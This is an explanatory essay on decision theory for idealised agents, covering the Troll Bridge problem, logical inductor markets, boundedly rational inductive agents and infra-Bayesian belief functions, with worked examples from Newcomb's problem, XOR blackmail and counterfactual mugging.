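The pseudonymous researcher Diffractor argued in *Musings on Exploration* (2018) that no agent should have to pass the Troll Bridge problem. Most methods of learning by trial have some feature that a troll could target. If an agent tries options whose information looks valuable, the troll can blow up the bridge whenever that value is above some threshold. Even a person might never learn to cross if the troll reacted to the thought "I feel like doing something unusual". The troll makes randomised trials misleading, and these are a basic tool for finding out what causes what.

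Diffractor still opposes forced exploration, because it would eventually make an agent launch a nuclear arsenal or overwrite its own code with random bits. One commenter replied that a logical inductor can simulate simpler agents facing similar problems and learns mostly from their explorations, so any one agent runs only a small risk. Diffractor answered that learning from simpler agents doesn't make an agent explore any less, because under the standard rule exploration never ends.

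Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) distinguishes these cases from Troll Bridge proper. A reinforcement learner that starts out optimistic about the bridge keeps crossing it, so whether it crosses depends on its initial beliefs. If a stricter troll punished every crossing not backed by a record of successful ones, no learner could ever cross safely, but nobody would call it irrational for staying away. In Troll Bridge, the agent refuses to cross regardless of its initial beliefs, even though it could simply cross. This answers part of Diffractor's complaint, because the agent refuses due to a fault in its Löbian reasoning, not just a lack of evidence.

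### A trader that resists the proof

In *Passing Troll Bridge*, Diffractor also tried to get an agent across the bridge. The agent chooses between actions, not policies. It gets 1 for crossing safely, 0.5 for staying and 0 if the bridge explodes.

The attempt begins with a loophole in the usual construction of a logical inductor, which gives each trader a budget and scales down any bet that could lose more than the budget allows. A bet on a proved sentence can't lose in any case that the theorem prover hasn't ruled out, so the budget doesn't limit it. Once a proof of $C$ appears, a small trader can buy a huge number of shares in $C$ and overwhelm a rich trader who favours crossing. The agent then doesn't cross, as step 3 of the proof requires. Diffractor concludes that an ordinary logical inductor can fail at Troll Bridge, and that the version in which a sentence's price jumps to a dollar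 once it is proved probably does fail.

The loophole also undermines Garrabrant's argument in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that a rich trader can keep an agent taking the \$5 forever. When the theorem prover proves that taking the \$10 yields \$10, a small trader can push the price of that theorem so close to a dollar that almost no probability is left for taking the \$10 and getting nothing. The agent then takes the \$10. The agent still isn't reliable, though. Diffractor strongly suspects that one could make an agent using any given inductor take either bill by choosing the order in which the inductor finds its proofs.

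Diffractor's remedy is to use a trader's budget and past losses to limit how many shares it may buy or sell, even in proved sentences. The resulting market isn't strictly a logical inductor, because a trader could exploit it by placing rapidly growing bets on settled sentences. But Diffractor reports that every theorem in the original paper still holds, since the traders in those proofs only need to make modest bets.

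In this market, a rich "enforcer" can keep the agent crossing. From a certain day on, it buys shares in "crossing succeeds" whenever they cost less than 51 cents, and spends everything it has if the price falls to 50.5 cents. Staying is worth 0.5, so crossing looks better as long as the enforcer has money. Traders who want to push the price lower have to sell the enforcer shares that usually pay a dollar. If 1% of crossings are explorations, the enforcer gains about 48 cents a share on average. A proof of $C$ would no longer guarantee that the agent stays, because the enforcer could keep the price above 50 cents despite the proof. Step 3 therefore fails, so Löb's theorem can't be applied.

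This result assumes that the enforcer starts with enough money and that the theorem prover doesn't report explosions sooner than safe crossings. The second assumption holds if the agent sees each result immediately. Diffractor also treats the exploration as truly random, and relies on an unproved but plausible claim that a trader making losing bets will almost never catch up with a much richer one. Under these conditions, the agent crosses on all later non-exploration rounds with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

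The agent expects crossing the bridge to go well because its designer funded the enforcer. A designer who mistakenly funded a pessimist could get the opposite result, and the troll would make the pessimist's bets come true. Diffractor calls the solution "horribly hacky" and expects a proper one not to need exploration steps.

### Estimates that don't follow the proof

In 2021, Demski objected that loosening the link between belief and proof is unprincipled. If a market's prices don't reflect a proof, traders can make a risk-free profit, so tightening the link improves the market's beliefs, but in the Troll Bridge problem it would make its decisions much worse. Demski wanted an agent that becomes certain of whatever it has proved and still crosses the bridge.

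He proposes that the agent keep a separate estimate for crossing instead of calculating it from its conditional probabilities. He argues that the two estimates should still agree in practice, because otherwise one can construct a Dutch book against the agent, a set of bets that it accepts one by one but that together are sure to lose. But they may disagree in hypothetical cases. If $C$ had a proof, the conditional estimate for crossing would fall to 0, but the separate estimate could stay at 10. The agent would then cross for a good reason and get 10, so the existence of a proof no longer makes $C$ true. No proof of $C$ appears, and the conditional estimate also stays high.

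The difficulty is to make the two estimates agree without forcing them to. Demski illustrates it with Newcomb's problem, using \$1 and \$10 for the two boxes and a perfect predictor. Most of the market believes that the agent's choice doesn't affect the contents, so taking both boxes always brings \$1 more than taking one. A rival trader believes, correctly, that taking one box brings \$10 and taking both brings \$1. If the agent takes one box and gets \$10, the majority concludes that both boxes would have brought \$11. Nothing ever tests this conclusion. Unlike a conditional contract, a bet on the separate estimate isn't refunded, so the rival probably loses its money for good even though its beliefs about the untaken action were correct. The method that gets the agent across the bridge therefore brings back the untaken-action problem in a worse form.

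Demski therefore also considers a new kind of conditional bet, which is refunded if the agent doesn't cross but whose price doesn't have to agree with a proof that crossing leads to disaster. He had not worked out how to build either version. Another possible way around the problem is to replace "provable" with "at least 95% probable", because Löb's theorem then fails. Eisenstat made this observation, and a commenter passed it on to Diffractor.

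### Hypotheses that must keep their promises

The auction agents of Oesterheld and colleagues, which don't use conditional estimates, meet an exact criterion for how an agent must test its options. In each round $t$, the agent faces a finite set of options, chooses one, announces an estimate $e_t$ of its reward, and receives a reward $r_t$. Estimates and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Options that the agent doesn't choose have no reward, not even a hypothetical one. A hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward $p_t$ for it. The agent rejects the hypothesis in any round where $p_t>e_t$.

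The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* for a given class of hypotheses if it meets two conditions. Its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run:

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-r_t)\le 0.$$

It must also cover every hypothesis in the class. This means that it either rejects the hypothesis only finitely often, or has a set $M$ of test rounds, in all of which it did what the hypothesis recommends, such that the hypothesis's record

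$$\ell_T=\sum_{t\in M,\;t\le T}(r_t-p_t)$$

goes to minus infinity along the rounds $T$ in which the agent rejects it.

Suppose that in every round the agent can choose either a sure payment $x_t$ or a bet that pays the value of a distant binary digit of π, which it can't predict. A hypothesis that recommends the sure payment and promises $x_t$ is always right, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least $x_t$. The bet pays more than 0.49 on average, so a hypothesis that recommends it and promises 0.49 means the estimate must eventually be at least 0.49 too. The same holds for any promise below one half. Both kinds of hypothesis are needed for the conclusion. Since the agent's rewards have to match its estimates on average, it must learn to bet on the digit when $x_t$ is below one half and take the payment when it is above.

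Oesterheld and colleagues deliberately leave out the rewards of unchosen options. A common standard in learning theory is to minimise regret, the gap between the reward the agent got and the reward the best option would have given. In one of their versions of Newcomb's problem, an agent sure to take one box gets 0.75, but taking both would have given it 1, so its regret is 0.25. An agent sure to take both gets 0.25 and has no regret. An agent that minimised regret would therefore take both boxes and get the smaller reward.

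Satisfying the criterion does not guarantee that an agent will learn to cross Troll Bridge. An agent might cross only in exploration rounds and be blown up each time. The hypothesis "cross and get 1" then loses a full point in every test, so its record goes to minus infinity and the agent may reject it forever. The criterion requires tests, but it allows them to happen only in rounds where testing leads to a bad outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues use this freedom to prove that two agents that satisfy the criterion can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent tests overambitious hypotheses only in rounds where the other player keeps the tester's reward low. The same theorem also allows many worse outcomes, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself.

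Their auction has no separate exploration rounds. Each hypothesis bids the smaller of its promise and its wealth. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward, and this counts as a test. So a troll that blew up the bridge during tests would blow it up at every crossing, and the agent would be right to stay away. If the troll didn't blow up the bridge during tests, a hypothesis that promised a reward of 1 for crossing would keep its promise, and the agent would learn to cross.

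Testing loses some reward even without a troll. Every hypothesis starts with no wealth and receives a small allowance each round. Each hypothesis's allowances must sum to infinity so that none is permanently shut out. One allowance that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest gives $1/(n\,i^2)$ to the $i$th hypothesis in round $n$. Suppose a reliable hypothesis always bids 0.5. If the first hypothesis predicts a reward of 1 but always yields 0, it can win at most 14 of the first 1,000 rounds before its money runs out. But the tenth hypothesis, even if it is right, can't bid above 0.5 for about $3\times10^{21}$ rounds. Their conditions also permit a larger allowance of $1/(\sqrt{n}\,i^2)$, which cuts the wait to about 660 rounds but lets the first hypothesis waste almost 100 of them.

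The agent also needs more computing power than its hypotheses. If a hypothesis could predict the agent's action, it could always recommend a different one and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would keep rejecting it without ever testing it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an agent covering all hypotheses within a given time bound must exceed that bound, though only by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly. Their guarantee of good behaviour applies only in the long run and only to the current round's reward, so an action that brings a high reward now but ruins every later round counts as a success.

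The options can be policies, but the waiting time then grows with the length of the list. With the more generous allowance, the hypothesis that recommends the last of 1,024 policies would need about 69 billion rounds to outbid a reliable promise of 0.5.

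## Infra-Bayesian hypotheses that give every policy an outcome

In the auction of Oesterheld and colleagues, each hypothesis concerns one option at a time, and the agent has to try that option to find out whether it yields the promised reward. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis covers every policy, so the agent can use it to predict what would happen under a policy it has never followed, without needing a probability that it will follow that policy.

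Vanessa Kosoy developed the theory with Diffractor, who also worked on the Troll Bridge problem. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* starts from a weakness in ordinary Bayesian learning. A Bayesian agent spreads probability over hypotheses, each of which gives an exact probability to everything the agent might observe. The main guarantees for such agents assume that one of the hypotheses is true. But the world contains the agent itself and may contain more powerful computers, so an exact description of the world won't fit inside the agent, a problem called non-realizability. On the AXRP podcast, Kosoy described predictors as a special case of this problem. If Omega can simulate the agent, the agent can't also simulate Omega, so none of its hypotheses describes Omega exactly.

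An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes some features of the world and leaves the rest open. Kosoy's example is an endless sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0. The hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that make the even-numbered bits 0, whatever they predict for the others. A Bayesian could average these distributions into one, but the average would assign specific probabilities to the odd-numbered bits, and these could be badly wrong if the process behind those bits is too complex for the agent to compute. Keeping the whole set avoids assigning specific probabilities to those bits, and this kind of uncertainty is called Knightian uncertainty.

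### Assuming the worst within a hypothesis

Without probabilities for the members of the set, the agent can't take an average over them. It uses the lowest expected utility that any member gives:

$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_{\Psi}[U]=\min_{\mu\in\Psi}\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[U],$$

where $\Psi$ is the set, $\mu$ is a distribution in it and $U$ is the utility. The agent then chooses whatever makes this minimum as high as possible, a rule known as maximin.

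Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) and tested it on a two-armed slot machine. The first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process resets both probabilities every round. The agent pulls the second arm because its worst-case probability is higher, 0.4 compared with 0.3. It keeps choosing that arm even if the first has been paying more, because the hypothesis doesn't connect past rounds with the next one.

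An agent that assumed the worst about everything would be useless, since in the worst case a meteor kills it whatever it does. But the agent can hold a prior over many hypotheses, as a Bayesian does. If hypothesis $\Psi_i$ has prior weight $\zeta_i$, an option's total value is

$$\sum_i \zeta_i\,\min_{\mu\in\Psi_i}\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[U].$$

The agent assumes the worst case within each hypothesis, then averages across hypotheses. Suppose it assigns 90% probability to a hypothesis under which option A is worth 0.6 and option B is worth 0.5, and 10% to one under which anything might happen. Both options have a worst case of 0 under the second hypothesis, so their total values are 0.54 and 0.45, and the agent chooses A, as it would have without the second hypothesis.

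Even within a single hypothesis, worst-case valuation can keep an agent from taking a good action for as long as the hypothesis allows that the action might be a trap. In another of Aryal and colleagues' tests, one arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability of 70% and the other with a probability of 30%, and in "risky" worlds the better arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky. When 99% of worlds were risky, its median shortfall against the best policy was 9.60. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior did equally well, but one that began 99% sure the world was safe fell short by 609.60. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent fell short by 39.60 and a Bayesian with the correct prior by only 0.40. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world loses 0.4 on average relative to the better arm, so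 the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm about 99 times.

### From sets of distributions to belief functions

The possible outcomes depend on what an agent does. A belief function $\Theta$ takes a policy $\pi$ and returns a set $\Theta(\pi)$ of outcome measures. An outcome measure is like a probability distribution over whole histories of actions and observations, but its total may differ from 1. A policy's value is the lowest expected utility under any measure in its set.

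A conditional belief has a different form. An agent that conditions on its policy starts from a single distribution $P$ over policies and histories together, and calculates

$$P(h\mid\Pi=\pi)=\frac{P(h,\;\Pi=\pi)}{P(\Pi=\pi)}.$$

The denominator is the agent's probability of choosing $\pi$, so the problem with zero and tiny probabilities returns. A belief function takes the policy as an input, so it has no denominator. The environments in *UDT1.01* also take the policy as an input, but they return one distribution, while a belief function returns a set.

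The sets can be wrong, because a belief function can give a bad outcome to a good policy and still be well formed. Using a belief function avoids the division by zero, but it doesn't explain where the agent got that belief function.

Aryal and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem is a simple example in which the experimenters supply it. The transparent box holds \$1, and the opaque box holds \$10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box. A policy is a probability $p$ of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy $\alpha$ reads the policy and fills the box with probability $p(2\alpha-1)+(1-\alpha)$. The expected payoff in dollars is therefore

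$$10\,\big[p(2\alpha-1)+(1-\alpha)\big]+(1-p).$$

Raising $p$ from 0 to 1 gains $10(2\alpha-1)$ from the opaque box and loses the extra dollar, so taking one box is better whenever $\alpha$ is above 0.55. The agent switched at that accuracy, but it had nothing to learn because its model already contained the payoffs, the accuracy and the way the prediction depends on the policy.

Diffractor and Kosoy prefer belief functions to sets of ordinary environments, which return an observation after each action, because different sets of environments can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose an agent chooses once between actions 0 and 1 and then sees outcome 0 or 1. A set contains one environment that always gives outcome 0 and another that always gives outcome 1. Adding a third environment, in which the outcome copies the action, leaves the belief function unchanged, because whichever action the agent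 chooses, one of the first two environments already gives the same outcome as the third.

### Writing each policy into its own environment

Ordinary environments have another limitation. They respond to the agent's actions and have no access to its policy, so none of them can contain a predictor that is right about whatever the agent would do. Diffractor and Kosoy get round this with an imaginary outcome called Nirvana, which has infinite reward. For a problem with a predictor, the construction goes as follows:

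1. List every policy the agent could have.
2. For each policy on the list, build an ordinary environment in which the predictor acts as if the agent had that policy.
3. Add a rule to each environment. If the agent ever does something that the written-in policy would not do, it goes to Nirvana and the history ends.
4. Put all these environments into one set, and value each of the agent's policies by the worst environment in the set.

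With the usual amounts in Newcomb's problem, this gives two environments:

| Agent's policy | Environment that predicts one box | Environment that predicts two boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | \$1,000,000 | Nirvana | \$1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Nirvana | \$1,000 | \$1,000 |

A false prediction leads to infinite reward, so the worst case is always the environment that predicts correctly, and the agent takes one box. The outcome depends on the agent's policy because the worst-case environment is different for each policy, even though no single environment in the set responds to the policy.

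Kosoy defends having the agent believe that a false prediction leads to infinite reward, or Nirvana, on the grounds that experience never contradicts this belief. A good predictor's predictions don't turn out false, so the agent never sees what follows when they do. The agent also doesn't pursue Nirvana, because it judges each policy by the worst case in a set of environments, and the set must contain at least one environment in which that policy never reaches Nirvana.

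The reward has to be infinite because a false prediction might do a lot of harm before anything exposes it. Suppose ordinary utilities run from 0 to 1, a correct prediction would bring the agent 0.5, and a false one brings it nothing unless a test exposes the error, which happens 1% of the time. If Nirvana were worth 1, the environment with the false prediction would have an expected value of 0.01 and become the worst case. With an infinite reward, its expected value is infinite even though exposure is unlikely, but this doesn't help if a false prediction has no chance of being exposed. Diffractor and Kosoy also consider a Nirvana worth 1 in every later round, which makes the mathematics cleaner and fits learning theory better but covers fewer decision problems.

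The infinite version also requires policies that don't randomise. An agent that randomised internally at each step would depart from every written-in policy with some probability, so all its options would have infinite value. An agent that wants to randomise must instead take the definite action of consulting a random number generator in its environment. One advantage is that Diffractor and Vanessa can then describe cases where the generator is biased, missing or visible to an opponent.

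### Treating a false prediction as a contradiction

Kosoy told AXRP that Nirvana began as an ad hoc idea. She and Diffractor later noticed that they could replace it with an empty set of possible outcomes, which represents something the hypothesis rules out. The minimum over an empty set is infinity by convention, so they no longer needed to add the infinite reward separately.

A 2025 formulation develops this idea using losses between 0 and 1 instead of rewards, so the agent tries to minimise its highest expected loss. Each state of the environment records a written-in policy and the observations so far. The problem continues as usual if the agent acts as the written-in policy would, but any other action is a contradiction, and the probability of that branch is removed. The remaining probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the probability of a contradiction. When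 the round ends, the next one can start with any written-in policy.

The expected loss of an outcome measure $\theta$ is $\sum_h\theta(h)L(h)$, where $L(h)$ is the loss in history $h$. Missing probability adds nothing to this sum, so a contradiction counts as a loss of zero, the best possible result. In Newcomb's problem, let \$1,000,000 be a loss of 0 and \$1,000 a loss of 1. If the agent takes both boxes, the environment that predicts one box has no probability left, so its expected loss is 0. The other environment's expected loss is 1, so the highest is 1. If the agent takes one box, the expected loss is 0 in both environments, so the agent takes one box, as before.

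XOR blackmail shows the partial loss of probability at work. A house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would do \$1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict the owner. The blackmailer sends a letter demanding \$1,000 only when exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner will refuse. (XOR is the logical operation "one or the other but not both".)

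Paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites. The owner's policy only determines when the letter arrives, which is in the 99% of cases where the house is sound if the owner would pay, and in the 1% where it isn't if the owner would refuse. Paying still looks attractive once the letter has arrived, because an owner who pays can infer that the house is free of termites and loses only \$1,000, while an owner who refuses can infer a loss of \$1,000,000.

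Let \$1,000,000 be a loss of 1, so that \$1,000 is a loss of 0.001. The expected losses are:

| Owner's policy | Environment that predicts payment | Environment that predicts refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.01099 | 0 | 0.01099 |
| Refuse | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The top left entry is $0.99\times0.001+0.01\times1$. In the environment that predicts refusal, a letter arrives only if there are termites, which has probability 1%. An owner who pays on receiving the letter contradicts the prediction, so that 1% of probability is removed, along with all of the loss. The other 99% has no termites and no letter, so the entry for paying in this environment is 0.

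If the environment predicts payment but the owner refuses, the owner gets a letter 99% of the time, and that probability disappears. In the remaining 1%, there are termites and no letter, and the loss is still 1. The expected loss is therefore 0.01, the same as when the environment correctly predicts refusal. Refusing has a lower worst-case loss than paying by 0.00099, which is the \$990 that a policy of paying costs on average.

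### When maximin gives the updateless choice

These results are instances of a general theorem. Let $S$ be a set of policy-dependent environments of the kind used in *UDT1.01*. Diffractor and Kosoy show how to turn $S$ into a belief function $\Theta$ for which

$$\underset{\pi}{\arg\max}\;\min_{\mu\in\Theta(\pi)}\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[U]\;=\;\underset{\pi}{\arg\max}\;\inf_{e\in S}\mathbb{E}_{\pi\cdot e}[U],$$

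whatever the utility function $U$. Here $\pi\cdot e$ is the distribution over histories that results when policy $\pi$ meets environment $e$. The right-hand side chooses a whole policy from the original standpoint by its worst result in $S$. If $S$ contains a single environment, there is no worst case to take, and the rule is exactly UDT 1.1. The predictors in $S$ don't have to be accurate, because an environment can respond to the policy in any way, or not at all.

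The theorem requires that what an agent would do in the very distant future has little effect on what happens now, and that this holds to the same degree throughout $S$. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, this allows an Omega that fills the box only if the agent will take one box in each of the next 100 rounds, but not one that requires the agent to do so forever, because then a change of policy in round one billion would empty the box today. The same condition ensures that a best policy exists.

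The theorem shows that an agent with the right belief function makes the updateless choice. Diffractor called this kind of analysis cheating, in a sense, because it assumes the agent already has the correct hypothesis. In terms of the relocation argument, the values of unchosen policies come from $S$, which the theorem takes as given.

An agent that assumed the best case, and expected infinite punishment after any false prediction, would also take one box in Newcomb's problem, so the right answer there doesn't depend on assuming the worst case. Kosoy prefers the worst case because it provides a guarantee that the best case doesn't. If the true environment fits a hypothesis, a policy does at least as well there as its worst case under that hypothesis.

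### Updating without abandoning the plan

A policy that maximises the worst case often hedges, giving up something in one situation to protect against a bad result in another. An agent that forgets the other situations when it updates loses its reason to hedge. Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate this with an agent that sees how a fair coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which of two environments it is in. COPY gives a reward of 1 if the agent names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. REVERSE HEADS always gives 0.5 after tails, but after heads it gives 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

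Saying "tails" after tails is clearly right, since it helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. That leaves the choice after heads:

| What the agent says after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

In each sum, the first number comes from the case where the coin lands tails and the second from the case where it lands heads. The best plan is to say "tails" either way. Suppose the coin lands heads, and the agent simply updates each environment and drops the first numbers. Either answer then yields 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so both answers have a worst case of 0 and the agent no longer sees any reason to follow its plan.

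The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by keeping the first numbers. Each element of a hypothesis is a pair $(m,b)$, where $m$ is a measure over histories and $b$ is an amount of utility already accounted for. The pair's value is the expected utility under $m$ plus $b$. When the agent observes an event, it removes from $m$ every history in which the event didn't happen and adds to $b$ the utility those histories would have contributed. In the example, COPY carries forward 0.5 and REVERSE HEADS carries forward 0.25, so the comparison after heads is the same as in the table. The agent then rescales all the pairs together, which doesn't affect the ranking. Diffractor and Kosoy prove that the updated agent ranks its remaining options as it would have ranked them at the start, given what it does in the other situations.

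The same bookkeeping makes the agent pay in counterfactual mugging. After tails, the environment where the predictor expects payment carries forward $0.5\times10{,}000=5{,}000$ dollars from heads, and the environment where the predictor expects refusal carries forward nothing. Paying contradicts the prediction of refusal, so its worst case is the other environment, where it is worth $5{,}000-50=4{,}950$ dollars. Refusing is worth \$0 in its worst case. If the agent dropped the carried amounts, paying would be worth −\$50 and the agent would refuse.

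Unlike Bayes' rule, this update requires the agent to know its utility function and what it would have done in situations that didn't arise, because calculating $b$ depends on both. Diffractor acknowledges that real agents don't know their whole policy, and treats the update as a theoretical standard.

### Five-and-ten without a probability for either bill

In the five-and-ten problem, the correct belief function assigns an outcome of \$5 to the policy of taking the \$5 and \$10 to the policy of taking the \$10. The agent compares the two and takes the \$10. There is no price for "the agent takes 10" that a rich trader could push towards zero, and no conditional probability that becomes undefined. A proof that the agent takes the \$5 wouldn't matter either, because the agent doesn't value the \$10 by supposing that it takes the \$10 and reasoning from there.

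Troll Bridge becomes nearly as simple if the policy determines what the agent intends and chance reverses that intention, say, 1% of the time. In Demski's version, staying is worth 5, a safe crossing 10 and an explosion 0. An agent that intends to cross therefore gets $0.99\times10+0.01\times5=9.95$ on average, and one that intends to stay gets $0.99\times5+0.01\times0=4.95$. The belief function contains both numbers, so the agent chooses to cross.

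In both cases the difficulty disappears because the hypothesis already contains the correct outcomes. The cosmic-ray example from Demski and Garrabrant shows how much depends on writing the hypothesis well. Let going left be worth 0.4, going right 0.5, and any action caused by a cosmic ray 0. Suppose that the agent doesn't have a belief function yet and has to derive one from beliefs about what it will do. For each action, it keeps the histories in which it takes that action and treats the rest as contradictions, which count as a utility of 1. It then takes the worst case. Three ways of describing the situation lead to different results:

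| Hypothesis | Value of left | Value of right |
|---|---|---|
| One distribution: 99.9% left, 0.1% right because of a ray | 0.4006 | 0.999 |
| Two distributions: certainly left, or certainly right because of a ray | 0.4 | 0 |
| Two distributions: an intention to go left or to go right, which a ray reverses 0.1% of the time | 0.4006 | 0.5005 |

With the single distribution, the agent goes right only because the hypothesis makes going right improbable. The chicken rule similarly makes a proof-based agent take an action, but only if the agent has proved that it won't take it. Here improbability is enough, which would be dangerous if the improbable action were launching a nuclear weapon. The hypothesis can avoid this by leaving the agent's choice open, with at least one distribution in the set for each thing the agent might do. An action's value then comes from the distributions in which the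 agent probably takes it.

The other two descriptions both leave the choice open, and the agent acts sensibly on each. It should go left if deciding to go right really does bring on the cosmic rays, and right if the rays strike equally rarely either way. But suppose the rays are rare and the agent holds only the hypothesis in the middle row. It then goes left every time and never sees anything that conflicts with that hypothesis. The untaken-action problem recurs as a mistaken hypothesis, even though every quantity the agent uses is well defined.

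### Is this evidential decision theory in disguise?

The action rule values an action by conditioning on it, which philosophers call evidential decision theory. It recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem because doing so is strong evidence that the box is full. One reader of infra-Bayesianism objected that Nirvana is an elaborate way to do the same thing. An evidential agent that gave zero probability to every world where Omega errs would compare the same two outcomes, \$1,000,000 and \$1,000, and make the same choice.

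Defenders of the theory concede the point for Newcomb's problem. The two approaches differ on counterfactual mugging. After tails, an evidential agent refuses to pay, like any agent that follows the action rule, while the infra-Bayesian agent pays because it still counts the \$5,000 it carried forward. They also differ on XOR blackmail, where only the evidential agent pays after reading the letter.

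The reply works against an evidential agent that updates on what it sees. It has less force against one that conditions on its whole policy from its prior, as UDT 1.1 does, because that agent also pays Omega and refuses the blackmailer. It differs from the infra-Bayesian agent in needing a positive probability for every policy it compares, even in Newcomb's problem.

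## When a false prediction can never be exposed

Treating false predictions as contradictions works only if the agent can reach a situation where it can act against the prediction. In one version of Newcomb's problem, a false prediction prevents the agent from reaching that situation.

Both boxes are now transparent. The small one holds \$1,000. Omega, a perfect predictor, puts \$1,000,000 in the large one if the agent would take only the large box on seeing it full, and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent looks at the boxes and then chooses. A policy specifies what the agent does if the large box is empty and what it does if the box is full, so there are four policies. The policy (both, one) means taking both boxes if the large one is empty and only the large one if it is full, and the other names follow the same pattern.

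Let \$1,000,000 be a loss of 0 and \$0 a loss of 1, so that \$1,000 is a loss of 0.999:

| Policy | What a perfect Omega does | Agent gets | Actual loss | Worst case in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (one, one) | Fills the box | \$1,000,000 | 0 | 1 |
| (one, both) | Leaves it empty | \$0 | 1 | 1 |
| (both, one) | Fills the box | \$1,000,000 | 0 | 0.999 |
| (both, both) | Leaves it empty | \$1,000 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

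The last column is the highest loss across four environments, one for each policy that Omega might predict. Take an agent whose policy is (both, one):

- If Omega predicts (one, one) or (both, one), the box is full and the agent takes it, for a loss of 0.
- If Omega predicts (one, both), the box is empty. The agent takes both boxes, which contradicts the prediction and counts as a loss of 0.
- If Omega predicts (both, both), the box is again empty and the agent takes both, exactly as Omega predicted. It gets \$1,000, for a loss of 0.999.

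The prediction of (both, both) is false, because this agent would take only the large box if it were full. But the box is empty, so the agent never faces the choice that would show this. The other policies have a similar worst case, and the agent expects an empty box whatever it decides to do if the box is full.

The model therefore ranks (both, one) and (both, both) equally, although the first brings \$1,000,000 and the second \$1,000. It also ties (one, one) with (one, both) for last place, although (one, one) brings \$1,000,000 too. Repeating the game doesn't break the tie, because the model allows Omega to make the same false prediction in every round.

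### Preventing a bad situation and bringing about a good one

A small change to the rules removes the difficulty. Suppose Omega leaves the large box empty if the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty, and otherwise fills it. The best policy is now (one, both). The agent would take only the large box if it were empty, and get nothing, so Omega fills it and the agent takes both boxes for \$1,001,000.

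The model handles this case correctly. If Omega falsely predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing the large one empty, it leaves that box empty. The agent then takes only the empty box, which contradicts the prediction. On a scale where \$1,001,000 is a loss of 0 and \$1,000 is a loss of 1, the worst-case loss is 0 for (one, both), about 0.001 for (one, one), and 1 for the two policies that take both boxes when the large one is empty.

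In each version, the agent must be willing to give up \$1,000 in one situation to influence Omega's prediction. When Omega's choice depends on what the agent would do with an empty box, the agent must be willing to make a bad situation worse in order to prevent it. If Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would take the \$1,000, the agent finds the box empty and can prove Omega wrong by leaving the money. When the choice depends on what the agent would do with a full box, the agent must be willing to give up the \$1,000 in a good situation in order to bring it about. The same false prediction then prevents the good situation, so the agent never gets the chance to make the sacrifice.

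Perfect prediction causes no problem in counterfactual mugging. The coin lands tails half the time whatever the agent's policy is, so an agent that would pay can always contradict a prediction that it would refuse.

### Pseudocausality

Pseudocausality is the condition that separates these cases. Let $\nu$ be a decision problem with a perfect predictor. Let $\operatorname{supp}(\nu^\pi)$ be the set of histories that have positive probability when the agent follows policy $\pi$. Let $C_\pi$ be the set of histories in which every action is the one $\pi$ would choose, whatever the observations are. The problem satisfies pseudocausality if it has an optimal policy $\pi^*$ such that, for every policy $\pi$,

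$$\operatorname{supp}(\nu^\pi)\subseteq C_{\pi^*}\;\Longrightarrow\;\pi\text{ is also optimal.}$$

In words, every policy worse than the optimal policy $\pi^*$ differs from it in at least one situation that the worse policy meets. If one did not, an agent following $\pi^*$ could be treated as though it had that worse policy, and nothing it did would contradict this.

The full-box version has two optimal policies, (both, one) and (one, one), and both fail the test. An agent following (both, both) has only one possible history, in which it sees an empty box, takes both boxes and gets only \$1,000. The policy (both, one) would also take both on seeing an empty box. An agent following (one, both) can only see an empty box and take it alone, as (one, one) would, and it gets nothing.

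The empty-box version passes because every worse policy differs from the optimal one, (one, both), in a situation the agent actually encounters under that worse policy. Under (one, one), the agent sees a full box and takes only that, but the optimal policy is to take both. Under the other two policies, the agent sees an empty box and takes both, but the optimal policy is to take one.

A theorem connects this condition to good choices. Let $M_\nu$ be the infra-Bayesian model of the repeated problem, in which Omega may predict any policy at the start of each round. Let $L_\gamma$ be the average loss over all rounds, with weights that fall by a factor $\gamma$ from one round to the next. If $\nu$ satisfies pseudocausality, then

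$$\lim_{\gamma\to1}\left|\,\min_\pi \mathbb{E}_{M_\nu^\pi}[L_\gamma]-\min_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\nu^\pi}[L_\gamma]\,\right|=0.$$

As the agent gives more weight to distant rounds, the lowest loss it can guarantee in the model approaches the lowest loss possible in the problem. Policies that become optimal in the model in this limit also become optimal in the problem.

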